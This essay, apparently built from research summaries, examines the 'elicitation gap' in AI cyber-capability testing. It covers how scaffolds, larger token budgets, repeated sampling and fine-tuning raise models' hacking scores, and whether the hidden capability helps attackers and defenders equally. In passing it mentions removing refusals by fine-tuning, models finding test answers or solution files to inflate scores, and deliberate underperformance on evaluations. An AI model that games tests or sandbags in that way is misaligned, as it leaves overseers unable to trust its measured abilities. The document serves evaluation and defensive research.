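# Whether the Elicitation Gap Benefits Attackers and Defenders Symmetrically

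## What the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an AI model gets in a published test and the score a person or organisation could get from the same model with more effort. The term comes up mainly in the study of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, where developers and governments use test scores to decide how widely to release a model and how heavily to guard it. If a model can do more than its score suggests, both attackers and defenders may be able to do more with it. "Defender" can mean the owner of a computer system, the people who make or maintain its software, or an outside researcher they pay to report flaws. Most of the argument over who gains from the gap concerns cybersecurity, because there both sides can use the same models for much the same work.

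### How a test produces a score

A dangerous-capability test measures a stand-in for the real harm. Testing how well a model breaks into real hospitals would be unethical, so testers build practice systems with security flaws and count how many the model gets into. They usually use capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises in which the testers hide a string of characters (the flag) where only a successful intruder should be able to read it. A model solves the task by submitting the right string, which a few lines of code can check. The flag therefore gives the model or its operator a success signal, which is feedback on whether an attempt has worked. The published score is typically the share of tasks solved.

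That share depends on many decisions that the testers make beforehand. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers the wording of the prompt, how hard the model reasons, how many attempts count, whether its safeguards stay on, and which provider runs it. The testers also set a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt, which determines most of what the attempt costs. When a task takes many steps, the software around the model, called the harness, also matters a great deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls its hacking score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". The testers used a harness that wasn't tuned for cybersecurity, and they concede that a stronger one could raise the score materially, though they doubt it would change the overall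 picture.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model that completes a task in such a test has conclusively shown that it can, whereas a model that fails has shown little. It may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of budget one step from the end, needed a tool it wasn't given, or refused on safety grounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a model, so its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

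The bound applies only to the kind of tasks in the test. A model that solves 60% of a standard set of exercises will probably solve about 60% of similar exercises, but that doesn't show how it would perform against a real company's network. The bound also assumes that the model worked out the answers itself. NAAIMES warns that models sometimes look up the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, and that training data may have contained the questions. Any of these can raise a score above the model's real ability.

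### Three ways to get more out of a model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task after its original training is over, through better tools, more attempts, more computation or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2025, includes techniques ranging from carefully worded prompts to teams of model copies that criticise one another's work. Three methods produce most of the gains in cybersecurity, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all.

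Suppose testers write a small file server with a classic flaw, a buffer overflow. The server sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a file name, then copies in whatever a visitor sends. A name that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can make the server run the visitor's instructions. The flag is in a file that only the server can open. A model given the source code and a single question may well identify the faulty line, but it will not get the flag because it cannot run anything.

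**Scaffolding** is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Here it might be a command line, a debugger, a file for notes, and a program that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. The model can then send an overlong name, watch the server crash, read in the debugger where the excess landed, and adjust. Every round uses tokens, so if the budget runs out after the tenth crash, the test records a failure even if the eleventh try would have worked. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows at first, then 71% in a single attempt with a new scaffold, and 100% with several attempts.

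Those several attempts are the second method. **Sampling** means running a model many times on one task and keeping any attempt that succeeds. If the scaffolded model gets the flag in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, 64% in twenty, and more than 99% in a hundred. Testers write "pass@5" or "pass@100" for scores that count a task as solved if any of five or a hundred attempts succeeds. A reader who overlooks the number after the @ can badly misjudge a model.

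The formula overstates the benefit of sampling in two ways. First, runs of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, and if the model never comes up with the right idea, p is zero and no number of runs will help. Second, sampling requires a success signal or a person with time to check a hundred transcripts. On the practice server, the flag provides this signal automatically.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. The operator could collect records of successful break-ins on similar practice servers and train the model to imitate them, or have it attempt thousands of such servers and reward it whenever it finds a flag. If this raised p from 5% to 30%, the operator would need seven runs instead of 45 for a 90% chance of success. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. It requires either a developer that offers it as a service or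 an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

Fine-tuning sometimes recovers abilities that simpler methods cannot. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ways of recovering an ability from models that researchers had deliberately altered to conceal it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. A deliberately hidden ability may not behave like one that has simply gone unused, so the experiment is better evidence of what a prompt-only test can miss than of how much unused ability ordinary models have. The result of fine-tuning also depends on the training material. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a state may hold a private database of software vulnerabilities that the testers have never seen, in which case the testers' own fine-tuning is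 weaker evidence than it seems.

### A different gap for every actor

The methods cost money, skill and access, which people have in very different amounts. A model therefore has no single elicitation gap. It has one for each actor:

*elicitation gap = the actor's achievable score − the published score*

Both scores refer to the same tasks. If the published score is 40% (these figures are also invented), a state agency with experienced engineers, private training examples and a large computing budget might reach 75%, a gap of 35 points. A novice who types questions into a public chatbot, runs into refusals and gives up after two tries might manage 10%, a gap of minus 30 points.

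A negative gap is consistent with the lower-bound argument. If testers publish their best score, the best score anyone can achieve is at least that high, because the testers are among the actors. Any other actor may still fall well short of the published score. Testers often have advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are classified and hard to estimate. Testers lose much of their advantage if the developer releases the weights or a thief leaks them.

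Actors differ in more than money. UK AISI lists technical skill in elicitation, expertise in the subject itself (needed to write good prompts and judge the answers) and access to computation. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, classifies attackers by six attributes, including organisational capacity and time horizon, and asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better fits what a given attacker could sustain. For the file server above, the chance of success is 23% at pass@5, while success is nearly certain at pass@100.

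### Bounding people and bounding models

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets a limit on what the model might do without an adversary, if something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not. Deliberate underperformance in tests is a problem for generalization-bounding elicitation. Only human-bounding elicitation matters to the question of attackers and defenders, because that question concerns people who are trying to use a model.

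The method uses a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, as a substitute for real attackers. The result holds only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. Comparing the two groups' labour and skill is fairly simple for a fixed model in fixed conditions.

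The elicitation gap gets harder to estimate over time because better scaffolds and training methods keep appearing. No developer can hire a team that represents the whole research community that will work on an open-weight model for years after its release. Any developer can repeat its tests as methods improve. If the results get worse, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, but one that has published the weights can't take them back.

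### What developers promise, and what reviewers found

Several large developers have published safety frameworks, documents that set capability thresholds and tie safeguards to them. If testers put less effort into elicitation than real attackers do, they may place a model below a threshold that attackers later get it to cross, and the company will release it with too little protection. Testers who go far beyond any plausible attacker cause the company to restrict legitimate users, including defenders, to prevent harm that nobody is able to cause. This is the reasoning behind the idea that elicitation effort should match that of the attackers a company is trying to guard against.

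Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests should approximate everything the adversary in the company's threat model could extract. That means using the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Even then, OpenAI treats a one-time effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, repeats the point and adds safety margins. The company has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. The thresholds can also assume elicitation. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the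 right tools and access".

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justified its elicitation methods as thorough enough, including against realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each, and five companies zero. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation.

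These grades measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They are also becoming outdated. Anthropic issued a substantially new policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

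A deeper problem is that "match the attacker" means little until somebody describes the attacker. Zhang reviewed the twelve companies' policies as of April 2026 and found that their descriptions varied widely. The start-up Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no particular attacker. Outsiders can check whether testers spent as much as Magic's undergraduate could, but not whether they matched a "well-resourced" actor, so the promise depends on the company's own judgement of whom it should fear.

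The dispute over the gap starts from this uncertainty. One side holds that determined attackers will extract abilities that testers missed, so published scores and the trends forecasters draw from them understate what attackers could do. The other side replies that defenders can also use tools, repeated attempts and extra training, so the hidden capability helps both.

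## Whether published trends understate what attackers could do

Forecasters often estimate how fast AI hacking is improving by fitting a trend to the test scores of successive models. UK AISI publishes one such trend, based on each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Every model was capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this cap understates what the models can do. AISI keeps the cap because without it recent models solve nearly everything in the test suite, which makes a horizon impossible to calculate.

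The objection that such a trend understates attackers combines two claims, that each score is too low when it is published and that the scores rise too slowly. These claims need different evidence. Suppose a determined attacker could always reach five times the published horizon. The attacker's horizon would then also double every 4.7 months, so a forecaster using the published figures would be about eleven months behind but right about the pace. The published scores rise too slowly only if the gap widens as new models come out. A company can correct for a constant gap with a fixed safety margin, but a widening gap eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

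### How a fixed budget can hide growth

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, success on hacking tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens a model could use. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For a single model that gives

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

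where a sets the model's starting level and b is the number of points it gains from each tenfold increase in budget. If testers allow 2 million tokens and an attacker pays for 50 million, the attacker has 25 times as many, which is about 1.4 tenfold increases, and the gap is 1.4 × b.

Take two invented models. The older one gains 5 points per tenfold increase and the newer one gains 18.

| | Score at 2 million tokens | Score at 50 million tokens | Gap |
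|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 17% | 7 points |
| Newer model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Progress between them | 10 points | 28 points | 18 points |

A trend measured at 2 million tokens shows 10 points of progress between two models. An attacker who uses 50 million tokens on each model sees 28 points of progress, so the published trend misses 18. If both models had gained 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the attacker would have beaten the published score by 25 points each time, and progress would have been 10 points at either budget. A gain of 18 points per tenfold increase isn't far-fetched. AISI gives a hypothetical example with the same rate, in which a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million.

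The gap can also widen without any change in the models. When tokens get cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy more of them, while a tester keeps the old token cap so that results stay comparable. If the price fell tenfold, the attacker in the example would gain another 18 points with the newer model.

### What larger budgets add

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens or turns rarely changed the result of a hacking test. Models lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from mistakes, and stopped making progress early. AISI and Irregular each used a private set of hacking tasks to compare models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run when the run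 grew too long for the model to process at once.

The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The extra effort was cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 for the easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones and close to $100 for a few. Testing gets expensive because testers run many tasks several times each, but an attacker with one target needs far fewer runs.

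An attacker might not want the largest budget, though. Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell at first as the budget grew, then rose because the model had already made a fatal error in a growing share of the longest runs. The cheapest way to break into a system may therefore be to use a smaller budget than the one that gives the highest score. The study had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

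Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect using the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget went from 2 million tokens to 10 million. The estimate more than tripled, which is good support for the claim that published trends understate the level of capability. Lyptus suspects that its growth rate is also an underestimate, but a result for one model can't establish that.

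Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model must chain many steps together, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it to reach the next. One required a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This required no particular technical skill from the operator, whereas building a better scaffold or fine-tuning a model takes expertise.

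### Whether newer models gain more

Testing the growth claim requires comparing generations of models over the same range of budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) does this for six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five without. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. All the models used the same simple scaffold, so differences between them did not come from better tools.

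For cybersecurity, the researchers reused runs that AISI had collected under similar conditions. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with 50 million tokens each. Five of the ten had also attempted The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, with up to 100 million tokens.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap. This alone proves little about growth, because a model counted as "still improving" if it gained just one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The comparison between generations is better evidence. McFadyen and colleagues measured each model's average gain per tenfold increase (the b in the formula) from the point where the model first passed 5% success. Newer models tended to have larger gains. The rank correlation between gain and release date was 0.944,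 where 1 would mean that every newer model had gained more than every older one.

The widening comes from hard tasks. Between the oldest model and the newest, the chance of solving a task of average difficulty in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, newer models wrote less text to reach a solution, and the newest wrote about 60% less than the oldest by the paper's estimate. A small budget may therefore hide less of a new model's ability on an easy target than it hid of an old one's.

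AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the time horizon at the current frontier is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* reports corresponding doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger. Even the slower of these is much faster than the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February, so a forecaster who extrapolated the February trend would have underestimated the pace even if there were no elicitation gap.

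AISI also found a likely reason for the widening. The number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take to do the same task, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A model capable of ten-hour tasks therefore reaches the cap far more often than one that can only manage twenty-minute tasks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

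The horizon figures are approximate. When AISI described its suite earlier in 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks. AISI's posts and the paper by McFadyen and colleagues use mostly the same private set of hacking tasks, so they are effectively one body of evidence. Irregular's tests provide a partial check on it.

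The design of a test can also produce a widening gap. Models with middling scores gain the most from more tokens, because the weakest models can't solve almost any of the tasks and the strongest have almost none left to solve. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, probably for these opposite reasons. If testers keep the same tasks while models improve, the measured gap will eventually shrink, even if attackers' real advantage over the published score does not.

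### Where extra tokens add little

Larger token budgets produced small gains on two software engineering tests, partly because the budgets were not raised by much. McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the largest budgets in common use, from about 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix and extend real software, and from 7.3 million to 10 million on TerminalBench, where they work at a command line. Scores rose by 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.3 points on TerminalBench. The TerminalBench gain is substantial relative to the increase in budget, at about 9 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro.

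The medical test HealthBench is a clearer counterexample. When the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, the average score rose by 0.3 points. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and least where feedback is weak or missing. If that's right, hacking is among the fields where a large budget helps most, and the gap on hacking tests is a poor guide to the gap on tests of biological or medical knowledge.

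*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that runs which used more tokens on software engineering tasks were not reliably more successful, and that human ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Both results seem to conflict with AISI's because the studies measured different things. A run is often long because the model is stuck, and a lower token limit wouldn't necessarily have helped it. AISI also looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, across tasks that would take a person from minutes to many hours, whereas only three of the 500 software tasks were in the category above four hours. The finding is still a useful warning that using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

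### Repeated attempts and retraining

An attacker can elicit more from a model by letting one attempt run longer, sampling many attempts, or fine-tuning the model. The growth claim has much less support for the last two methods.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on all five non-hacking tests, but newer models tended to benefit less on each. On the mathematics test, which had only twelve problems, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The comparison left out hacking tasks, but if the same pattern holds there, the elicitation gap may be narrowing from one model generation to the next for an attacker who spreads a fixed budget over many attempts.

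OpenAI looked for hidden abilities in its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers gave the model a command line and a web browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, rewarding it for success. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, its score rose by less than the margin of error. Neither training it to imitate another model's successful runs nor having it choose among several candidate actions at each step raised the score by more than four points. On five cyber ranges, every version of the model scored zero unless it received hints.

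Repeated sampling helped, but slowly. In the sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, Wallace and colleagues replaced k with k^α, where an α below 1 allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. If α were 0.5, for example, a hundred attempts would help only as much as ten independent ones. Their fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

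OpenAI's explanation of why the training failed limits what one can conclude from the failure. gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to use tools. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and training on a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these problems. The researchers also say they had no real, previously unknown software flaws to train on and their scaffolds were basic.

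Other researchers have also raised the scores of other models. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on just 486 successful runs and raised scores by up to 9.9 points. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end AI chip, with no help from a stronger model. They improved an older Qwen model's score on exercises from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Their methods included extra attempts, longer runs, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, and training the model on its own successes.

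These results may mean that fine-tuning adds most when a model's developer hasn't already trained it hard for this kind of work. If so, the gap that outsiders can close by fine-tuning may shrink as developers do more of that training, which would count against the growth claim. The evidence for this is thin, because the three studies used different models, tasks and methods. They also all date from 2025, and current open-weight models are far more capable than the ones they used, so the gpt-oss result is a poor basis for predicting what fine-tuning could add to a model released in late 2026.

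### Practice targets and real ones

AISI's ranges are small networks without active defences, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The current curves therefore show how far a model gets when it doesn't need to avoid detection. On a monitored network, every extra hour of activity gives defenders another chance to notice it, so a larger budget could help much less there. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges.

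Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that an attacker can't. An attacker who has downloaded a program can start it fresh for each attempt. If a login page locks the account after a few failures, the attacker has to do most of the work of improving the model beforehand, on something else.

The hacking runs also came with an automatic success signal. AISI had collected no hacking runs without one, so McFadyen and colleagues could compare runs with and without the signal only on their five other tests. The signal mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where allowing further answers added 25.2 points with the signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three tests, the signal made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

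Even the results without a signal overstate what an attacker could do, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. An attacker would have to work out which one it was. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. A small pilot suggested that another model could often pick out the right answer, which would recover much of the loss on some tests.

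How much this matters depends on the attack. Wei and colleagues argue that hackers can usually tell whether an attack worked, because a forged signature passes or a closed database opens. That is convincing for someone attacking a copy of a program, where a crash or a successful break-in is easy to see. An intruder in a company's network has a harder time judging success, because nothing confirms that the security staff haven't noticed or that the files being stolen are the valuable ones.

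### Which attackers can use the gap

The level claim is well supported for attackers who let a model run longer against software they can test in private. This group is large, because each attempt costs tens of dollars and takes little skill. In a study by the American research organisation RAND, novices and technical users found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. Better models and better scaffolds both contributed to that change, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap, but it suggests that a user no longer needs specialist skill to score as well as a specialist on an exercise.

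The growth claim holds for the same method and the same kind of target, but it is less certain because it rests on about a year of models and mostly on AISI's tasks. An attacker who depends on fine-tuning or on many short attempts can't assume the gap will widen with each new model. These experiments don't test either claim for intruders on live, monitored networks. People looking for flaws in software they can copy, run and crash as often as they like are best placed to exploit the gap, and the maintainers of that software can do the same.

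## The reply that defenders have the same tools

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whoever does it. If the maintainer in the file-server example gives a model the same debugger and as many tries as an attacker would, the maintainer will find the same crash and can repair the faulty line before anyone installs the server. On this view, the elicitation gap hides an ability to find flaws that either side can use. Any method that makes a model more useful to an attacker also makes testing before release more thorough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws first, so it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

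Some proponents think these tools are worth more to defenders than to attackers. Schneier (2026) argues this in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on the grounds that a patch denies the flaw to attackers forever. An attacker who finds the same flaw can rely on it only until someone repairs it.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the most optimistic version of this reply. It describes fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox, all found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier collaboration, using an older Anthropic model, had led to 22 security fixes. Mozilla reasons that attackers used to have an advantage because some flaws could be found only by people. An attacker could spend months of expert work on one such flaw, while Mozilla couldn't put the same effort into every part of the browser. If a model makes all of these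 flaws easy to find, the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla saw no kind of flaw that human experts could find and the model couldn't, and it concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all.

The count of 271 doesn't include the bugs the model missed. The rise from 22 combines the effect of a better model with that of any extra effort, so it doesn't measure elicitation. Mozilla also mentions a risk to its conclusion. If AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand, its bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

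### Building attack agents for defence

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that defenders can't wait for attackers to show what models can do. Ordinary targets used to be protected because skilled hackers were scarce and nobody could afford to design an attack for each small company. AI agents remove that protection because they can attack thousands of targets at little extra cost, so an attacker can fail at most of them and still make money. Refusals and output filters won't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model and retrains it. Defenders therefore need attack agents of their own, partly to learn which flaws an intruder could exploit, which ordinary flaw-detection tools predict poorly.

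The paper proposes three things:

- Researchers should build tests that cover every stage of an attack, including stages that current tests skip, such as chaining several exploits together.
- They should train agents on practice networks instead of relying on workflows that experts design by hand. An exploit either works or fails, which gives the training an automatic success signal.
- They should confine these agents to isolated, audited networks, and use the results to train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws.

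In effect, defenders would use fine-tuning to close the elicitation gap before attackers do. The paper concedes that good records of real attacks are hard to obtain and that keeping the finished agents from attackers would be difficult. It also considers the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable tools, and replies that early phishing kits were unreliable but still made money.

This argument better supports the claim that defenders need the tools than the claim that they benefit from them as much as attackers do. An attacker can use one agent against thousands of companies and profit even if few of the attacks succeed, but each company is protected only if someone finds and fixes its particular weakness. Zhuo and colleagues themselves cite a prediction that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders.

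### Outspending the attacker

Another version of the reply treats security as a spending contest. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) starts from AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, or about $12,500. AISI saw no sign that gains were levelling off. Breunig concludes that the owner of a system must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will, and compares this to cryptocurrencies that reward whoever does the most computation.

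Breunig concludes that companies should pool their spending on the open-source software they share, and that programmers should add a hardening stage in which a model looks for exploits until the money runs out. Cheaper tokens wouldn't let defenders spend less, because attackers could buy more tokens too. How much a defender must spend depends on how much an exploit is worth to an attacker.

The claim that using more tokens produces more progress has held up since April. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July AISI had counted four publicly released closed-weight models that had finished the range, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts. Breunig infers from performance on the range that a maintainer's spending will be as productive as an attacker's, but the range measures only how well a model breaks into a network.

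The programmer who writes as antirez objects to the analogy. Enough computation always solves a cryptocurrency puzzle, but repeated searches of the same code eventually stop turning up anything new, and the model's ability limits what they find. The example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that appears only when a missing check, an integer overflow and a supposedly impossible branch combine. When antirez tried weaker models on it, they sometimes flagged one of the pieces but didn't identify how they fitted together. In the sampling formula, p was zero, so no budget would have helped. This is one person's trial on one flaw, but it suggests that Breunig's argument needs a model that is able to find the flaw. Where neither side's affordable model can, the side with the better model, or earlier access to it, beats the side that spends more.

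### Four premises

The reply that hidden capability helps both sides depends on four premises:

1. Both sides can reach the model's full capability.
2. The methods that draw out more ability work as well on defensive tasks as on attacks.
3. Both sides will pay for these methods and persist with them.
4. A finding becomes protection.

Mozilla's experience fits all four, but Mozilla had early access to a leading model and a team that could put everything else aside to fix what it found. An owner who lacks the model, or has it but never runs it, gets none of the benefit.

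The premise about defensive tasks is most plausible for finding flaws, where attackers and defenders do the same work. Defenders also write patches, watch for intruders and respond to break-ins, and progress in finding flaws doesn't guarantee progress in these other tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that one model may improve the discovery of flaws while another improves patching or intrusion detection, and that the outcome depends on how those abilities interact.

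*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that theories in which growing investment eventually favours defence assume that companies will invest. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Even if all four premises hold, the claim that the gap is symmetric could mean several things:

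- Equal gains: extra effort multiplies both sides' success at their tasks by the same factor.
- Equal costs: each additional point of success costs both sides the same.
- Unchanged harm: after both sides have closed the gap, attackers cause as much damage as before.

Equal costs don't guarantee equal gains. If either side could raise its success rate by ten points for $1,000, but only the attacker spends the money, only the attacker improves. Even if both sides gained equally, the amount of harm could still change, though people who say "both sides have the same tools" often infer from equal gains that it won't.

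Harm has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The balance between attack and defence could refer to money spent, damage done, the power to coerce a rival, or the inconvenience of staying secure. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. For software flaws, the number an attacker can use is a workable starting measure, although one flaw in a hospital's network may matter more than fifty in a photo editor.

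### A simple search model

An illustrative model shows why equal gains can change the amount of harm. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw, and *d* the chance that the defender independently finds and fixes it first. The chance that the attacker ends up with a usable flaw is

a × (1 − d)

Suppose both chances start at 0.1, and better elicitation multiplies both by the same number, k.

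| k | Attacker finds the flaw | Defender fixes it first | Attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In a program with 200 such flaws, the attacker would have 18 usable ones at the start, 50 when both sides found five times as many, and none when both found everything. While both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so equal improvement gives the attacker more usable flaws than the defender's fixes remove. Once both find most of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. The number of usable flaws doesn't fall below 18 until both sides find more than 90% of the total. If both had started at 60%, any equal improvement would have helped the defender immediately.

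If returns diminish, the risk takes longer to start falling. Suppose k is instead the number of independent attempts each side makes, each with a 10% chance of success. Both sides would then need 22 attempts before the risk fell below 0.09 again, and it would never reach zero.

In the model, the share of flaws that the defender covers can also matter more than the ratio of the two budgets. If the attacker has a 0.1 chance of finding a flaw, doubling the defender's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the risk only from 0.09 to 0.08. A defender who fixes 95% of flaws first faces a risk of 0.05 even if the attacker finds every one.

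Equal skill at finding flaws isn't enough to make *a* and *d* equal, because *a* depends only on the attacker finding the flaw, while *d* depends on every step from getting access to the model to having a fix in place. If both sides find 80% of flaws but only half of the defender's fixes arrive in time, *d* is 0.4 and the risk is 0.48, three times the figure in the table.

### How the balance changes with investment

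This model is a simplified form of one that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, developed before language models could do this work. They considered zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's makers and users, and asked how many an attacker would acquire as both sides put more effort into looking. If a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the expected number is

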